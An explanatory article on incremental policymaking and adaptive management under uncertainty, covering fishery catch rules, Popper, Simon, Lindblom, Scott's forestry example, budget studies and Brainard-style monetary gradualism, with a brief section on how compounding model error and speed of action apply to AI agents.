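# Incrementalism and Adaptive Management: Making Policy in Small, Revisable Steps under Uncertainty

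## What choosing small, revisable steps means

Governments and other managers often have to act on systems they cannot predict well. Under two traditions of policymaking, they should move in small steps and revise often. *Incrementalism*, which comes from the study of public administration, means making policy by comparing a few options close to the present policy, choosing one, and returning to the problem later. *Adaptive management*, which comes from ecology, means managing a system through repeated decisions and monitoring the results to test rival models of how the system works. Both contrast with *comprehensive planning*, in which the planner fixes the goals first, examines all options and their consequences, and chooses the best option.

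Suppose a fishery manager must set a catch limit for a stock of 100,000 tonnes without knowing how fast the stock grows. The best estimate is 10% a year, so the manager plans to allow a catch of 10,000 tonnes every year for thirty years, which should keep the stock steady. If the true rate is 7%, the stock falls to 97,000 tonnes after one year and about 90,000 after three, and in the eighteenth year too few fish remain to fill the quota. This calculation ignores crowding. A thinned stock often grows faster for its size, which could delay or prevent the collapse. A manager who resets the limit every year may start with the same wrong estimate, but can notice the decline by the third or fourth year and cut the catch to about 6,300 tonnes. Noticing it depends on fish surveys, which are rough and can easily miss a fall of 3%.

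The two managers differ in how long they bind themselves. That is only one of five things that the phrase "short-horizon" tends to run together:

- *Look-ahead* is how many steps into the future a decision-maker predicts before acting. Either manager might project the stock for thirty years, or for one.
- *Valuation horizon* is how far into the future outcomes count in judging an action. A manager who cares only about this season's fleet gives no weight to the catch thirty years on, however well the models predict it.
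- *Commitment period* is how long a decision binds before the decision-maker reconsiders it: thirty years under the first plan, one year under the second.
- *Step size* is how far a new action departs from what the decision-maker has already tried. Going from 10,000 tonnes to 9,500 is a small step, and closing the fishery is a large one.
- *Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo the effects of an action, and at what cost. The manager can restore an old quota with a signature, but spawning fish take years to replace.

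### Setting the five separately

A fishery manager can revise policy every year and still plan for the state of the stock in thirty years. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) works in roughly this way. It sets its catch limit by a formula that its members agreed in advance, and its scientists pick the formula by testing candidates in a simulated fishery under a range of assumptions. According to CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)*, the current formula sets the limit for three years at a time and may change it by at most 3,000 tonnes. The commission tuned the formula to give an even chance that the spawning stock will be back to 30% of its original size by 2035. It also reviews the formula itself every six years, so the three-year commitment to a catch limit sits within a six-year commitment to the formula.

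The cap on step size can greatly reduce a change in the catch limit. In *Running the Cape Town Procedure for 2025*, Hillary, Preece and Davies (2025) fed the latest monitoring data into the formula and got a rise of 7,634 tonnes, or 37%, on the existing limit of 20,647, mostly because of high catch rates in the Japanese longline fleet. The cap cut the rise to 3,000 tonnes, for a recommended limit of 23,647 in 2027 to 2029. The previous change in the limits that CCSBT lists, from 17,647 tonnes to 20,647, was also exactly 3,000. Fishers therefore forgo catch that the formula would otherwise allow, and because the cap also applies to cuts, it would slow the response to a falling stock. Apparently for this reason, the objectives for Atlantic bluefin in ICCAT (2023), a document of the commission that manages Atlantic tunas, allow the limit to fall by up to 35% between periods but rise by no more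 than 20%.

Southern bluefin tuna recovered under the earlier version of the formula, from about 5% of the original spawning stock in 2010 to about 20% in 2020. Nobody ran the same fishery without the formula, so how much it contributed to the recovery is uncertain.

Look-ahead and valuation horizon are the pair of terms people most often confuse. *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems* (Walters and Hilborn, 1975) treats them separately. It considers a salmon manager who must choose each harvest while uncertain how productive the stock is. The manager wants to maximise the sum of all future catches, each multiplied by e^(−δt), where t is the time until the catch and δ is a discount rate. The discount rate sets the valuation horizon. If t is in years and δ is 0.05, a tonne caught thirty years from now is worth 22% of a tonne caught today; if δ is 0.2, it is worth 0.25%. Look-ahead is how far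 into the future the calculation extends. Walters and Hilborn worked backwards from about 20 generations ahead, having found that adding more did not change the answer. The manager still sets only the next harvest, then sees how many fish return and updates the estimates before choosing again.

The settings constrain one another a little, because predicting outcomes is useless if they carry no weight in the decision. But outcomes can carry weight even when no one can predict them. A manager with no idea how large the fish stock will be in 2050 can still leave more fish in the water for the sake of 2050.

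### Where the preference for small steps came from

The philosopher Karl Popper made the political argument for small, revisable steps. In a 1940 lecture, which the blogger leontrolski (2022) reprints in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, he contrasted two kinds of "social engineer". The utopian engineer holds that rational action must begin with a blueprint of the ideal society. The piecemeal engineer looks for the worst present evils and changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the arbitration courts. If such a reform goes wrong, Popper argued, "the damage is not very great, and a re-adjustment not very difficult."

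Most of Popper's case concerns the limits of knowledge. Nobody has the experience needed to foresee the results of rebuilding a whole society, and when many institutions change together, nobody can tell which change caused which effect. A sweeping plan also needs concentrated power and must override many complaints, and a government that silences complaints loses the means of finding out that its measures have failed. Finally, the work outlasts the people who began it, and if their successors want a different ideal, the steps already taken may have led the wrong way.

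Popper considered the objection that mechanical engineers design entire factories from blueprints. He answered that they can do so because a long run of small improvements to earlier machines has already taught them what works. His answer implies that large designs are acceptable within the range of past experience, so the right step size grows with knowledge. Popper's concern was the size and reversibility of the steps, and he allowed that the piecemeal engineer "may or may not" have a distant ideal.

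Popper did not define how small a "small" step must be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that when he wrote his major political works in the 1940s, he still classed at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. If the inventor of the distinction could class them that way, the distinction is hard to apply. The claim that small errors do little damage is also an assumption about the system, and it fails near a threshold, a point past which a system changes abruptly and may not return.

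Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, reached a related view by considering the limits of the person choosing. Standard economic theory assumed a chooser who knows the options, can attach a value to every outcome, and can work out which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that people facing complex choices perform these calculations. He proposed a simpler method, in which the chooser classes outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and searches until they find an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Someone selling a house may decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it, which is reasonable when offers arrive one by one and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. Simon also applied the method to chess, where eight moves by each side allow about 10^24 legal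 sequences. Looking only for clearly won positions reduced the lines worth examining to fewer than 100.

This approach became known as *bounded rationality*, and settling for an acceptable option as *satisficing*. It is an argument for limited search, not for limited change, since a government could satisfice by adopting a radical policy if that was the first acceptable option it found. The political scientist Charles Lindblom linked limited search to small changes in 1959, arguing that officials who cannot analyse everything do best to compare policies that differ only slightly from the current one.

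Ecologists, chiefly C. S. Holling and Carl Walters, reached similar conclusions in the 1970s, but Walters and Hilborn also argued, as Popper's followers might not expect, that a step can be too small to teach anything. They objected to the usual practice of estimating a stock's productivity and then fishing as though the estimate were correct. A fishery run like that can settle at a steady catch well below the best one, and because the catch hardly varies, managers never discover the mistake from the data. For the sockeye salmon of Canada's Fraser River, their analysis favoured deliberately letting more fish through to spawn, to find out whether larger runs would follow. The 1975 paper used the control engineers' term "adaptive control", but by 1978 Walters and Hilborn were using the newer name in a title, *Ecological Optimization and Adaptive Management*.

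### A forest planned for timber

In the opening chapter of *Seeing Like a State* (2020 edition), the political scientist James C. Scott uses an example from German forestry to argue against master plans. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a wood shortage and wanted predictable revenue from state forests. They started by counting the trees. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking abreast through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the matching colour, and the number of nails left over showed how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians then calculated the saleable timber in a standard tree of each size and drew up tables that foresters could use to estimate a whole forest's yield.

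Foresters then made the forest fit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and replaced mixed, mostly broadleaf woodland with straight rows of conifers of a single age, very often Norway spruce. The new forest reversed the decline in the wood supply and raised the return on the land, and forestry schools abroad copied the method. But peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines they had relied on the old woods for.

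The trouble came with the second planting. A forester whom Scott quotes put the loss of production at 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. According to Scott, the first crop had drawn on soil that the old forest had built up over a very long time, and clearing litter and dead wood stopped the soil from renewing itself. Trees of one species and one age were also more vulnerable to storms and pests.

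The foresters took a very large step, committed themselves to it for the life of a stand, which could be eighty years, and altered the soil in ways that were slow to undo. Scott nonetheless faults them for a "relatively short time horizon". This is consistent with their long plans, because they valued short- and intermediate-term timber revenue.

The example is weaker evidence for frequent revision than it first appears. A forester who reviewed the policy every year would have seen excellent growth for decades and planted more spruce. The growth measurements were accurate, but they did not cover the soil, which was deteriorating. Planting spruce on a few tracts and keeping the rest mixed would have helped more, because it would have limited the loss and left mixed forest for comparison. The 20 to 30% figure also compares later spruce with earlier spruce, not with the overcut woods that the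 spruce replaced. Scott offers the story as a metaphor for state planning, and one chosen case cannot show how often such plans fail. The advice he drew from the wider study, quoted in Working Library's *Take small steps*, does cover the foresters' mistakes: take small steps, favour reversibility, plan on surprises, and assume that people who join the project later will be able to improve it.

### Agents with poor models

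An *AI agent* is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions, observing what happens and acting again, with little or no human direction in between. For example, an agent might repair software by editing files and running tests, or it might steer a robot. To plan, an agent needs a *world model*, an internal means of predicting what its actions will do. This can be a separate simulator trained on records of past actions and their results, or it can be spread through the same network that picks the actions. *Model error* is the gap between what the model predicts and what happens.

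Model error tends to grow with each predicted step, because the model uses its own output as the next input. If each prediction adds a fresh error of at most ε, and the system multiplies any existing error by at most L at every step, the total error after n steps is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)). When ε is one unit, the limit after thirty steps is about 164 if L is 1.1, 30 if L is 1, and less than 10 if L is 0.9, as in a system that damps disturbances. How much errors compound therefore depends on the system as well as the model. A long chain of predictions can also lead the model into situations unlike any in its training data, where ε is larger.

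When policymakers observe the results of each action, they base their next prediction on those results instead of on an earlier prediction. Observing the results does not repair any harm the action has already done.

An agent in this position has much in common with the fishery manager, and some of the arguments for small steps don't require the manager to be human. Simon wrote of "organisms, including man", with limited information and computing power, and Walters and Hilborn took their method from control theory, a branch of engineering. Other arguments apply less well to an agent. Popper valued piecemeal reform partly because citizens find it easier to agree on, but an agent editing files has no electorate.

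The term *short-horizon agent* can mean an agent with a short look-ahead or one with a short valuation horizon. An agent with a short look-ahead may predict only two steps and still avoid actions that could do lasting damage, while one with a short valuation horizon may foresee the damage and give it no weight.

Agents also differ from public officials in speed, scale and number. The tuna commission changes its limit once every three years, which leaves time for surveys in between. A software agent can take thousands of small actions in an afternoon before anyone checks their combined effect, and it may act on systems that serve millions of people. A developer can also run many copies of one model, all with the same mistaken expectations. A hundred thousand copies may make the same small change everywhere on the same day, whereas Popper's reformer changes one institution and waits to see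 the result.

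## How incremental policymaking simplifies a decision

In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Charles Lindblom (1959) argues for small changes by imagining an administrator who must make policy on inflation and has too much to consider. Under the "root" method, the administrator lists every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the safety of small savings, and works out how much of each is worth how much of the others. The administrator then lists all possible policies, including abolishing markets and removing every public control, and compares them all with the help of price theory. Under the "branch" method, the administrator aims to keep prices level while considering one or two other goals, compares the few policies that come to mind, picks one, and expects to face the problem again soon.

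The root method starts from fundamentals each time, while the branch method grows out of the present situation. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through* reproduces the five contrasts that Lindblom drew between them, which come down to this:

| | Root | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Settle them before analysing policies | Choose values and policies together |
| Means and ends | Fix the ends, then look for means | Often drop the distinction |
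| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the chosen ends | Analysts agree on it, perhaps for different reasons |
| Scope | Cover every important factor | Leave out important outcomes, options and values |
| Theory | Rely on it heavily | Replace most of it with a succession of comparisons |

Lindblom (1961) soon applied the method to public money in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*. The US federal budget was then about $70 billion and filled 2,000 pages, and the committee hearings filled many thousands more. Lindblom doubted that any person or committee could make all the comparisons that a comprehensive review requires. Splitting the work among subcommittees helps, but somebody must still coordinate the parts, and each subcommittee develops its own goals.

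Charles Lindblom did not object to full analysis where it can work. He quoted Charles Hitch of RAND, an American research institute, who thought a simple model could capture most of what matters for traffic on the George Washington Bridge but almost nothing of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision.

### Six habits of an incremental decision-maker

The 1961 chapter gives the method six characteristics:

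1. The decision-maker considers only politically relevant options, which usually differ a little from existing policy.
2. The analysis covers only the respects in which those options differ.
3. Each choice is one in a succession of choices.
4. Values count at the margin. The decision-maker asks how much of one goal to give up for a little more of another, starting from the present position.
5. Judging what is desirable and finding out what will happen go on together.
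6. Only a few of the important values enter the analysis at all.

Considering only small changes leaves an official with far fewer options to compare. A tax system with ten rates, each with five possible values, has 5^10 possible settings, or about 9.8 million. An official who will move only one rate by one notch has at most 20 options, besides leaving the rates unchanged. When comparing two options that differ only in the duty on petrol, the official can also ignore every part of the economy that the duty does not affect.

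Weighing values at the margin also saves the official from having to rank all social goals. Economists describe these goals with a welfare function, W, which ranks every possible state of society. Lindblom's official never needs the whole function. For a small change, the effect on welfare is roughly ΔW ≈ w₁Δv₁ + w₂Δv₂ + …, where each Δv is the change in one value (employment, say) and each w is the weight that value carries near the present position. To choose between two budgets, one of which offers half a point less unemployment and half a point more inflation, the official has to decide only whether that trade is worth making, not how to trade the two when inflation is 20%. The approximation gets worse as the change gets larger, so it works best for small steps.

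Lindblom thought people often discover their values by choosing. Someone shopping for a car may not know that looks matter to them until they have to choose between two cars. Choosing without settling values first also helps legislatures politically, because members can agree on a sales tax without agreeing on what it is for.

In a footnote, he also drew the odd conclusion that if objectives emerge from the choice itself, the main mark of a rational decision is how accurately the decision-maker predicted the outcome, because nobody can judge the choice by objectives fixed beforehand. But a prediction can be accurate about everything it covers and still omit the most important consequence.

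### Leaving consequences to other people

Lindblom's boldest claim is that a decision-maker may neglect important consequences outright. The condition is that other decision-makers attend to them.

Lindblom's example is a large programme of highway spending. The president and some advisers agree on it to strengthen national defence, reduce congestion and promote economic development. They ignore how evenly the money is divided among the 50 states, as well as the effects on road deaths, the profits of existing toll roads, homes and recreation areas that would be destroyed, and church attendance. When the plan reaches Congress, if not before, the states and the toll-road authorities bargain for changes. Other groups wait until Congress is debating the plan, or complain to the officials who carry it out. Years later, church leaders notice that too many people are driving on Sundays and look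 for ways to win them back. They may never connect the drop in attendance with the highway programme, and in Lindblom's view they don't need to.

So an interest needs influence somewhere, at some time, but not in every decision. Lindblom accepted that a neglected value might go a decade before anyone acted on it. A ten-year delay may do little lasting harm to churchgoing, since a congregation can change the hour of its service, but residents who organise ten years after their neighbourhood is demolished cannot get it back. The argument therefore also requires that someone can still reverse or repair the harm when it comes to light, a condition Lindblom did not state.

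*Partisan mutual adjustment* is his name for the process that should pick up the neglected consequences. In it, decision-makers with different values adjust their decisions to one another's, without necessarily cooperating or even recognising a common problem. He described three forms of it, and one group may use all of them at once:

- In *atomistic* adjustment, each group ignores the effects of its decisions on others, and the others change course when those effects reach them. The church leaders adjust in this way.
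- In *deferential* adjustment, each group avoids policies that would harm another. A member of Congress may drop a proposal because it would conflict with the president's programme.
- In *strategic* adjustment, groups work on one another through argument, threats, promises, alliances or direct obstruction. The Pick–Sloan plan for the Missouri River came out of an exchange of promises between the Army Engineers and the Reclamation Bureau.

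Lindblom said only that atomistic adjustments could conceivably settle down. Whether they do depends on how strongly each side reacts. If two agencies each respond to the other's move with one half as large, a disturbance of 10 units shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. If each response is 20% larger than the move before it, the disturbance grows to 12, then 14.4, then about 17.3.

Incremental policymaking is attractive because nobody has to understand the whole problem. Coordination is a by-product, much as it is in a market. But a builder has to pay for the timber he uses, while highway planners pay nothing if their road empties a church. They learn of the harm only if somebody complains, so much depends on who can complain effectively.

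Lindblom offered his answer as a set of hypotheses that he wanted researched. He proposed that policy tends to respond more to widely or intensely held values, and that groups whose frustration threatens democratic consent can demand concessions for going along. He conceded that this can turn into blackmail, and that perhaps it had in the fight against desegregation. That case is awkward for the theory because white segregationists held their view intensely and had powerful allies in Congress, while southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting.

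### Small steps and limited analysis

Readers took "incremental" to describe both how far policy moves and how officials think about it. In a 1979 article, *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, Lindblom separated the two and divided the thinking into three kinds:

- *Incremental politics* is change by small political steps, whatever analysis lies behind them.
- *Simple incremental analysis* examines only options that differ slightly from present policy.
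- *Disjointed incrementalism* combines that restriction with other shortcuts: attending to ills more than ideals, trying and revising, exploring only some consequences, and leaving parts of the analysis to other partisans.
- *Strategic analysis* is any thoughtfully chosen set of simplifications, of which disjointed incrementalism is one.

A legislature can take a small step without any analysis by splitting the difference between two rival bills. A government can also use strategic analysis to choose a very large step. By 1979, Lindblom's main recommendation was strategic analysis. An analyst who tries to cover everything will still leave things out, so it is better to choose what to omit than to omit things by accident.

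### Inertia and unheard interests

In 1964 the political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied to Lindblom that the branch method suits only a fairly stable world, where present policy is already broadly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them are changing much. These conditions did not hold in the early years of nuclear power, when there was little past policy to adjust, or under racial segregation, where small adjustments could leave most of a bad policy in place. Dror also feared that calling muddling through a "science" would give officials a respectable excuse for inertia. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who shared some of these worries, proposed "mixed scanning", which combines broad review with incremental detail.

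Lindblom argued in 1979 that small steps need not mean slow change. They provoke less opposition, so a government can take them more often, and a quick succession of them may change more than an occasional large reform. A programme that grows by 5% a year doubles in a little over 14 years. Lindblom blamed inertia on the many opportunities to veto a change in American politics, which obstruct large steps as well as small ones.

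Small steps deal with the speed of policy change better than with its direction. A series of small improvements can end at a policy that any small change would make worse, even though a very different policy would be much better. The steps may also cross a threshold before anyone sees a warning, as Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner objected in 1979.

The charge that unorganised interests go unheard troubled Lindblom more. In 1959 he had written that almost every interest has its "watchdog" (quoted in Pal 2011, *Assessing incrementalism*). But people who are poor, scattered or not yet born often have a weak one or none. Lindblom replied in his 1961 chapter that central planners must also weigh interests somewhat arbitrarily, so mutual adjustment need only do better some of the time. This justifies comparing the two, as he asked, but gives no reason to expect mutual adjustment to do better in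 any particular case.

Lindblom later became gloomier, and by 1990, as Pal recounts, he was arguing that elites, chiefly in business, benefit from a "patterned impairment" in how ordinary citizens think. According to Atkinson (2011), in *Lindblom's lament*, he did not blame incrementalism for this impairment. He thought that governments consider an even narrower range of options than incremental theory predicts, which he attributed to conformity, inequality and political docility. If he was right, the condition he attached to neglect often fails, because people who don't recognise a harm to themselves will not press anyone to correct it.

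The balance of these arguments may also shift over time. *On democratic intelligence and failure* (Adam, Hurka and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the long debate over incrementalism for lacking a dynamic perspective, and considers two trends, growing political fragmentation and the accumulation of policies. Fragmentation could help or hurt, since more parties can mean more watchdogs but also more vetoes on any correction. It is harder to see how accumulation would help. Fifty policies in one field make 1,225 pairs that might interact, and a hundred make 4,950, so a small change to one policy could cause problems in more places.

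Britain's spatial policy, which tries to reduce economic differences between places, is an example of small steps without much learning. *‘Hyper-active incrementalism’ and the Westminster system of governance* traces the policy's history, describes it as short-term, reactive, fragmented, poorly evaluated and run from the centre, and finds that this pattern is speeding up. Revising a scheme often does little good if the government never found out what the previous version achieved. Central control also leaves less room for the local partisans that Lindblom's method relies on.

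### What budgets reveal

Budgets are a convenient place to check whether governments in fact make policy incrementally, because they record thousands of decisions in the same unit. In 1966 Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky published equations for 56 non-defence agencies of the US government, covering 1947 to 1963. In the simplest version, an agency requests a fixed multiple of what Congress gave it last year, and Congress grants a fixed share of the request:

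x_t = b·y_(t−1) + error

y_t = a·x_t + error

Here x_t is the request in year t and y_t is the appropriation. If each year an agency asks for 110% of the previous year's appropriation and Congress grants 95% of the request, the budget grows by 4.5% a year. Equations like this fitted the totals closely and held steady for years at a time, which looked like strong support for the incremental view.

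But a close fit to totals is a weak test. Suppose an agency's budget climbs steadily from $100 million to $400 million over those sixteen years. An equation with a typical error of $15 million would account for about 97% of the variation, even though that error is nearly as large as the average yearly increase of $19 million. The equation could predict the budget's size very well but its changes rather badly.

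In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) examined how policy changes from year to year. They wrote the incremental model as P_t = P_(t−1) + e_t, where this year's policy equals last year's plus a random adjustment. To allow for growth, they let each programme rise by a constant percentage, k, again with a random part. If each adjustment is the sum of many separate influences, the central limit theorem implies that the adjustments will roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

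The typical American programme grew by about 4% a year after 1947, but budget changes did not follow a bell curve. Inflation-adjusted changes in congressional budget authority from 1947 to 2003 were clustered much more tightly around the centre than in a bell curve, and far more of them were extreme. A few increases were so large that they raised the standard deviation of the raw figures to 343, compared with about 35 for the pooled figures. Other researchers found similar patterns in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets, American cities and Texas school districts. Long stability broken by bursts of change is called *punctuated equilibrium*.

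Jones and Baumgartner attribute abrupt policy changes to the way officials divide their attention. Officials would adjust smoothly if they weighed every signal in proportion to its importance, but they focus on one or two indicators and ignore the rest until they no longer can, and then they change policy abruptly. For instance, policymakers had plenty of information about prisoner abuse in Iraq but treated it as irrelevant until the photographs from Abu Ghraib prison appeared.

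Jones and Baumgartner's simulation illustrates the mechanism. They drew 10,000 values for each of five indicators, distorted each set with a different function, and combined the sets in a weighted sum. They then measured the sum's *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of each value's distance from the mean in standard deviations, which is highly sensitive to extremes. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The sum's kurtosis was 2.94 when the indicators had equal weights and 5.65 when one had 80% of the weight and the others had 5% each.

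If this explanation is right, the consequences that Lindblom allows policymakers to neglect return to the agenda, but often late and all at once, when they require a large correction.

The paper goes too far, though, in concluding that public budgeting "is not incremental." Its test concerns the shape of the distribution and reveals little about the size of the steps. The comparison curve has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which would put about half of all programmes more than 20 points away from average growth every year. Changes that large would hardly count as muddling through in Lindblom's sense. Real budgets moved less than this in most years and far more in a few, so small steps were the usual way of making policy but not the only one.

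Extreme changes do not have to come from lopsided attention either, because wars and financial crises are themselves rare and extreme. Five independent indicators of equal variance, each with a kurtosis of 13, add up to a total with a kurtosis of 5 even if officials weigh them all equally. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) partly answer this objection by comparing institutions within the same country, which face much the same events. They found higher kurtosis where decisions were harder to reach. An institution that makes small corrections difficult may therefore need large ones later.

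Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, fitted a single mathematical form, the power function, to budget changes in several Western democracies and linked the differences between countries to their formal institutions. However, Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), two of whom had worked on the 2009 paper, warn in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that the log-log plots researchers use to spot power laws can mislead. Their warning applies to the exact shape of the curve, not to the finding that there are more tiny and huge changes than expected.

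Lawmaking in the United States may be growing less incremental. In *The Decline of Incrementalism in U.S. Lawmaking*, Lewallen examines public laws from 1949 to 2022 and finds that incremental changes from one term to the next became less common and moderate changes became more common. He links this shift to 1990s reforms that made Congress more partisan and helped majority leaders enact their agenda. This suggests that incremental lawmaking depends on a legislature's rules and habits, which can change.

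### Which parts of the method survive

Lindblom's 1959 article had more than 8,400 citations by March 2014, but Jonathan Bendor, who built a formal model of incrementalism in 1995, calls it "a spent intellectual force" in *Incrementalism* (2015). Bendor separates Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning from the strategy Lindblom proposed to replace it. The criticism has held up because evidence has accumulated that individual thinking is limited and that conflicting preferences affect policy. The proposed strategy, disjointed incrementalism, has almost disappeared as a coherent whole.

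The parts of incrementalism are doing much better than the theory as a whole, especially in computer science and operations research. Bendor identifies *local search* (looking for options close to the present one), *iterative adaptation* (solving a problem in successive rounds) and *distributed intelligence* (putting many minds to work on it). People can use any of these without the others. *Jonathan Bendor* (Clausen, 2015) describes a hypothetical hospital team trying to reduce missed appointments. Moving the reminder from 72 hours beforehand to 24 is local search, but the team also copies the idea of on-site childcare from exercise clubs, which is a much bigger change from what the hospital already does.

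Bendor also finds these parts used alongside optimisation, which Lindblom had associated with the root method. Route planning can combine them. A van that must visit 20 places and return to the start has about 6 × 10^16 possible routes. A common type of program takes an existing route, tries all 170 ways of removing two links and reconnecting the pieces, adopts the best, and repeats until no such change shortens the trip. The search is local, but the program optimises within each round. It can test every change on a map before the van leaves, whereas a government may learn what a policy does only by adopting it. The program can still get stuck on a mediocre route that no single change improves, which is the kind of problem that worried Dror. Programmers commonly run the search from many random starting routes to address this, and keep the shortest result.

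## How large a step should be when effects are uncertain

Lindblom recommended small steps partly because officials are bad at predicting the results of large ones. Economists and political scientists have tested this advice with formal models and found that whether policymakers should do less when they know less depends on what is uncertain. Uncertainty about how strongly a policy works is usually a reason to do less, but uncertainty about how long a problem will last can be a reason to do more.

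### Brainard's case for doing less

The economist William Brainard gave the standard argument for caution. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered a policymaker who is unsure how the economy will respond to a policy. Suppose a government wants to raise some outcome, such as national output, by an amount T. It takes an action of size x, and the outcome changes by bx + e. Here b is the effect of each unit of action, and e covers all other disturbances, which average zero. The government does not know b exactly, only that it has mean m and variance s² and is unrelated to e. It wants to minimise the expected square of the miss, so a miss of 2 counts as four times as bad as a miss of 1:

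E(bx + e − T)² = (mx − T)² + s²x² + var(e)

The first term on the right is the square of the average miss. The second is the risk that the action itself creates, which grows with the square of the action. The third is the same whatever the government does. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best action:

x = mT / (m² + s²)

Let m be 1 and T be 2. A government that was sure of b would choose an action of 2. If each unit of action is equally likely to have an effect of 0.5 or 1.5, then s is 0.5 and the best action is 2/1.25, or 1.6. Leaving e aside, an action of 2 produces an outcome of 1 or 3, so the squared miss is 1 either way. An action of 1.6 produces 0.8 or 2.4, with squared misses of 1.44 and 0.16, which average 0.8. The government aims a little below the target because doing so reduces the expected squared miss by a fifth.

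The variance of e does not appear in the formula for the best action, so a government may have very little idea what will hit the economy next year and still have no reason to hold back. Economists call this *certainty equivalence*. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), lists three conditions for it: the policymaker minimises squared misses, the economy is linear, and the policymaker knows its structure. The Bank of England's *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* (1999) reports that, in a five-equation model of the British economy, more uncertainty about e left the best response to shocks unchanged, while more uncertainty about the economy's responses made it weaker.

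Central bankers liked the result. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), another Australian paper, quotes Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve. Blinder's advice was to work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty, "and then do less".

How much less the government should do depends on the ratio of s to m, since the best action is 1/(1 + (s/m)²) of the full one. If s is a tenth of m, the government should trim its action by 1%. If s is a quarter of m, it should trim by 6%, and it should cut the action in half only when s equals m. Ordinary doubt about a policy's strength therefore justifies little caution. The fraction doesn't depend on the size of the target, so the best step can still be large. If the target were 200, the best action in the example would be 160.

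A government that can act again will close the rest of the gap later. If b takes a new random value each time, the same formula applies to the remaining gap, and the expected gap in the example shrinks from 2 to 0.4 and then to 0.08. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends Brainard's analysis to many periods and finds that gradual adjustment is best in general. But the first step in the example is expected to close four-fifths of the gap, which is too large a step to count as muddling through.

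Brainard noticed that even this mild caution can disappear if b and e are related. If their covariance is c, the best action becomes (mT − c)/(m² + s²). Suppose a tax cut stimulates spending most when private demand is weakest, so that c is −0.75. The best action is then 2.2, which is more than a government with no doubts would choose.

The case for a smaller step also depends on averaging over good and bad outcomes. A government that wanted only to limit its worst possible miss would choose the full action of 2 in the original example, because it would then miss by at most 1. With an action of 1.6, it could fall short by 1.2.

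### Uncertainty about how long a problem will last

In Brainard's model, a government that does nothing takes no risk with b. But many problems grow or shrink by themselves, and waiting exposes the policymaker to uncertainty about that. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, examined this for inflation. The central bank in the model sets an interest rate, which affects output in the next period, and output affects inflation in the period after. Inflation also depends on its own past. Pinkwart (2010), in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, writes the inflation equation as

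π_(t+1) = α_(t+1)·π_t + β_(t+1)·y_t + η_(t+1)

where π is the gap between inflation and its target, y is the gap between output and its normal level, and η is a random shock. The number α measures persistence. If it is 1, excess inflation stays until the bank removes it, and if it is 0.5, half of it goes away in each period. The bank minimises the discounted sum of π² + λy², so λ is the weight it gives to steady output.

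When the bank does not know α, the variance of next period's inflation includes the variance of α multiplied by π_t². The further inflation is from its target today, the harder it is to predict tomorrow, so bringing inflation down also makes it more predictable. Söderström found that uncertainty about α therefore makes a stronger response optimal, while uncertainty about the other parameters weakens the best response, as in Brainard's model.

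A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose inflation is 4 points above target. The bank can remove x points now, at a loss of x² in output. The remaining gap is multiplied by α before next year, when the bank incurs a loss equal to the square of the result. If α has mean 1 and variance v, the expected total loss is x² + (1 + v)(4 − x)², and the best x is 4(1 + v)/(2 + v). If the bank is certain that α is 1, it removes 2 points. If α is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, v is 0.25 and the bank removes 2.22 points. That is 11% more than under certainty, whereas the same amount of uncertainty reduced the action by 20% in Brainard's example.

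The bank in this example holds back only because fighting inflation reduces output. If output did not matter to it, it would remove all 4 points at once, whether or not it was uncertain. In Söderström's full model, too, uncertainty leads to stronger action only if the bank gives some weight to output.

Real central banks face both kinds of uncertainty together. If the action in the calculation is also equally likely to have half or one and a half times its intended effect, independently of α, the best action is 1.95, almost the same as a bank with no doubts would choose. Slightly different numbers could put it above or below that bank's choice. In a separate paper, Söderström estimated a model of the US economy and found that accounting for uncertain parameters brought the best policy very close to what the Federal Reserve had done. Simpler models had implied that the Federal Reserve should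 act much more aggressively.

In 1979 Roger Craine had shown that uncertain persistence calls for stronger action even when the policymaker has only one goal, which seems to contradict Söderström. Pinkwart traced the difference to a step that most modellers treat as routine. Söderström measured inflation as a distance from its target and then assumed that α and the shocks were independent, which makes the risk from α vanish when inflation is on target. If the modeller instead assumes independence first, with inflation measured from zero, the risk vanishes only at zero inflation, and the bank should set a higher interest rate even when inflation is on target. How persistence and shocks are related has to be determined from data, and economists already disagree about how persistent inflation is.

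### Gradualism and its critics at the central banks

Central banks usually move interest rates in a series of small steps in the same direction, a practice called *gradualism*. In his speech *Gradualism*, Bernanke (2004), then a Federal Reserve governor, noted that the Fed cut its main rate by 6.75 percentage points from June 1989 to September 1992 in 24 moves, 21 of them by a quarter of a point. The alternative, which he called "cold turkey", is to estimate where the rate should end up and go there in one move.

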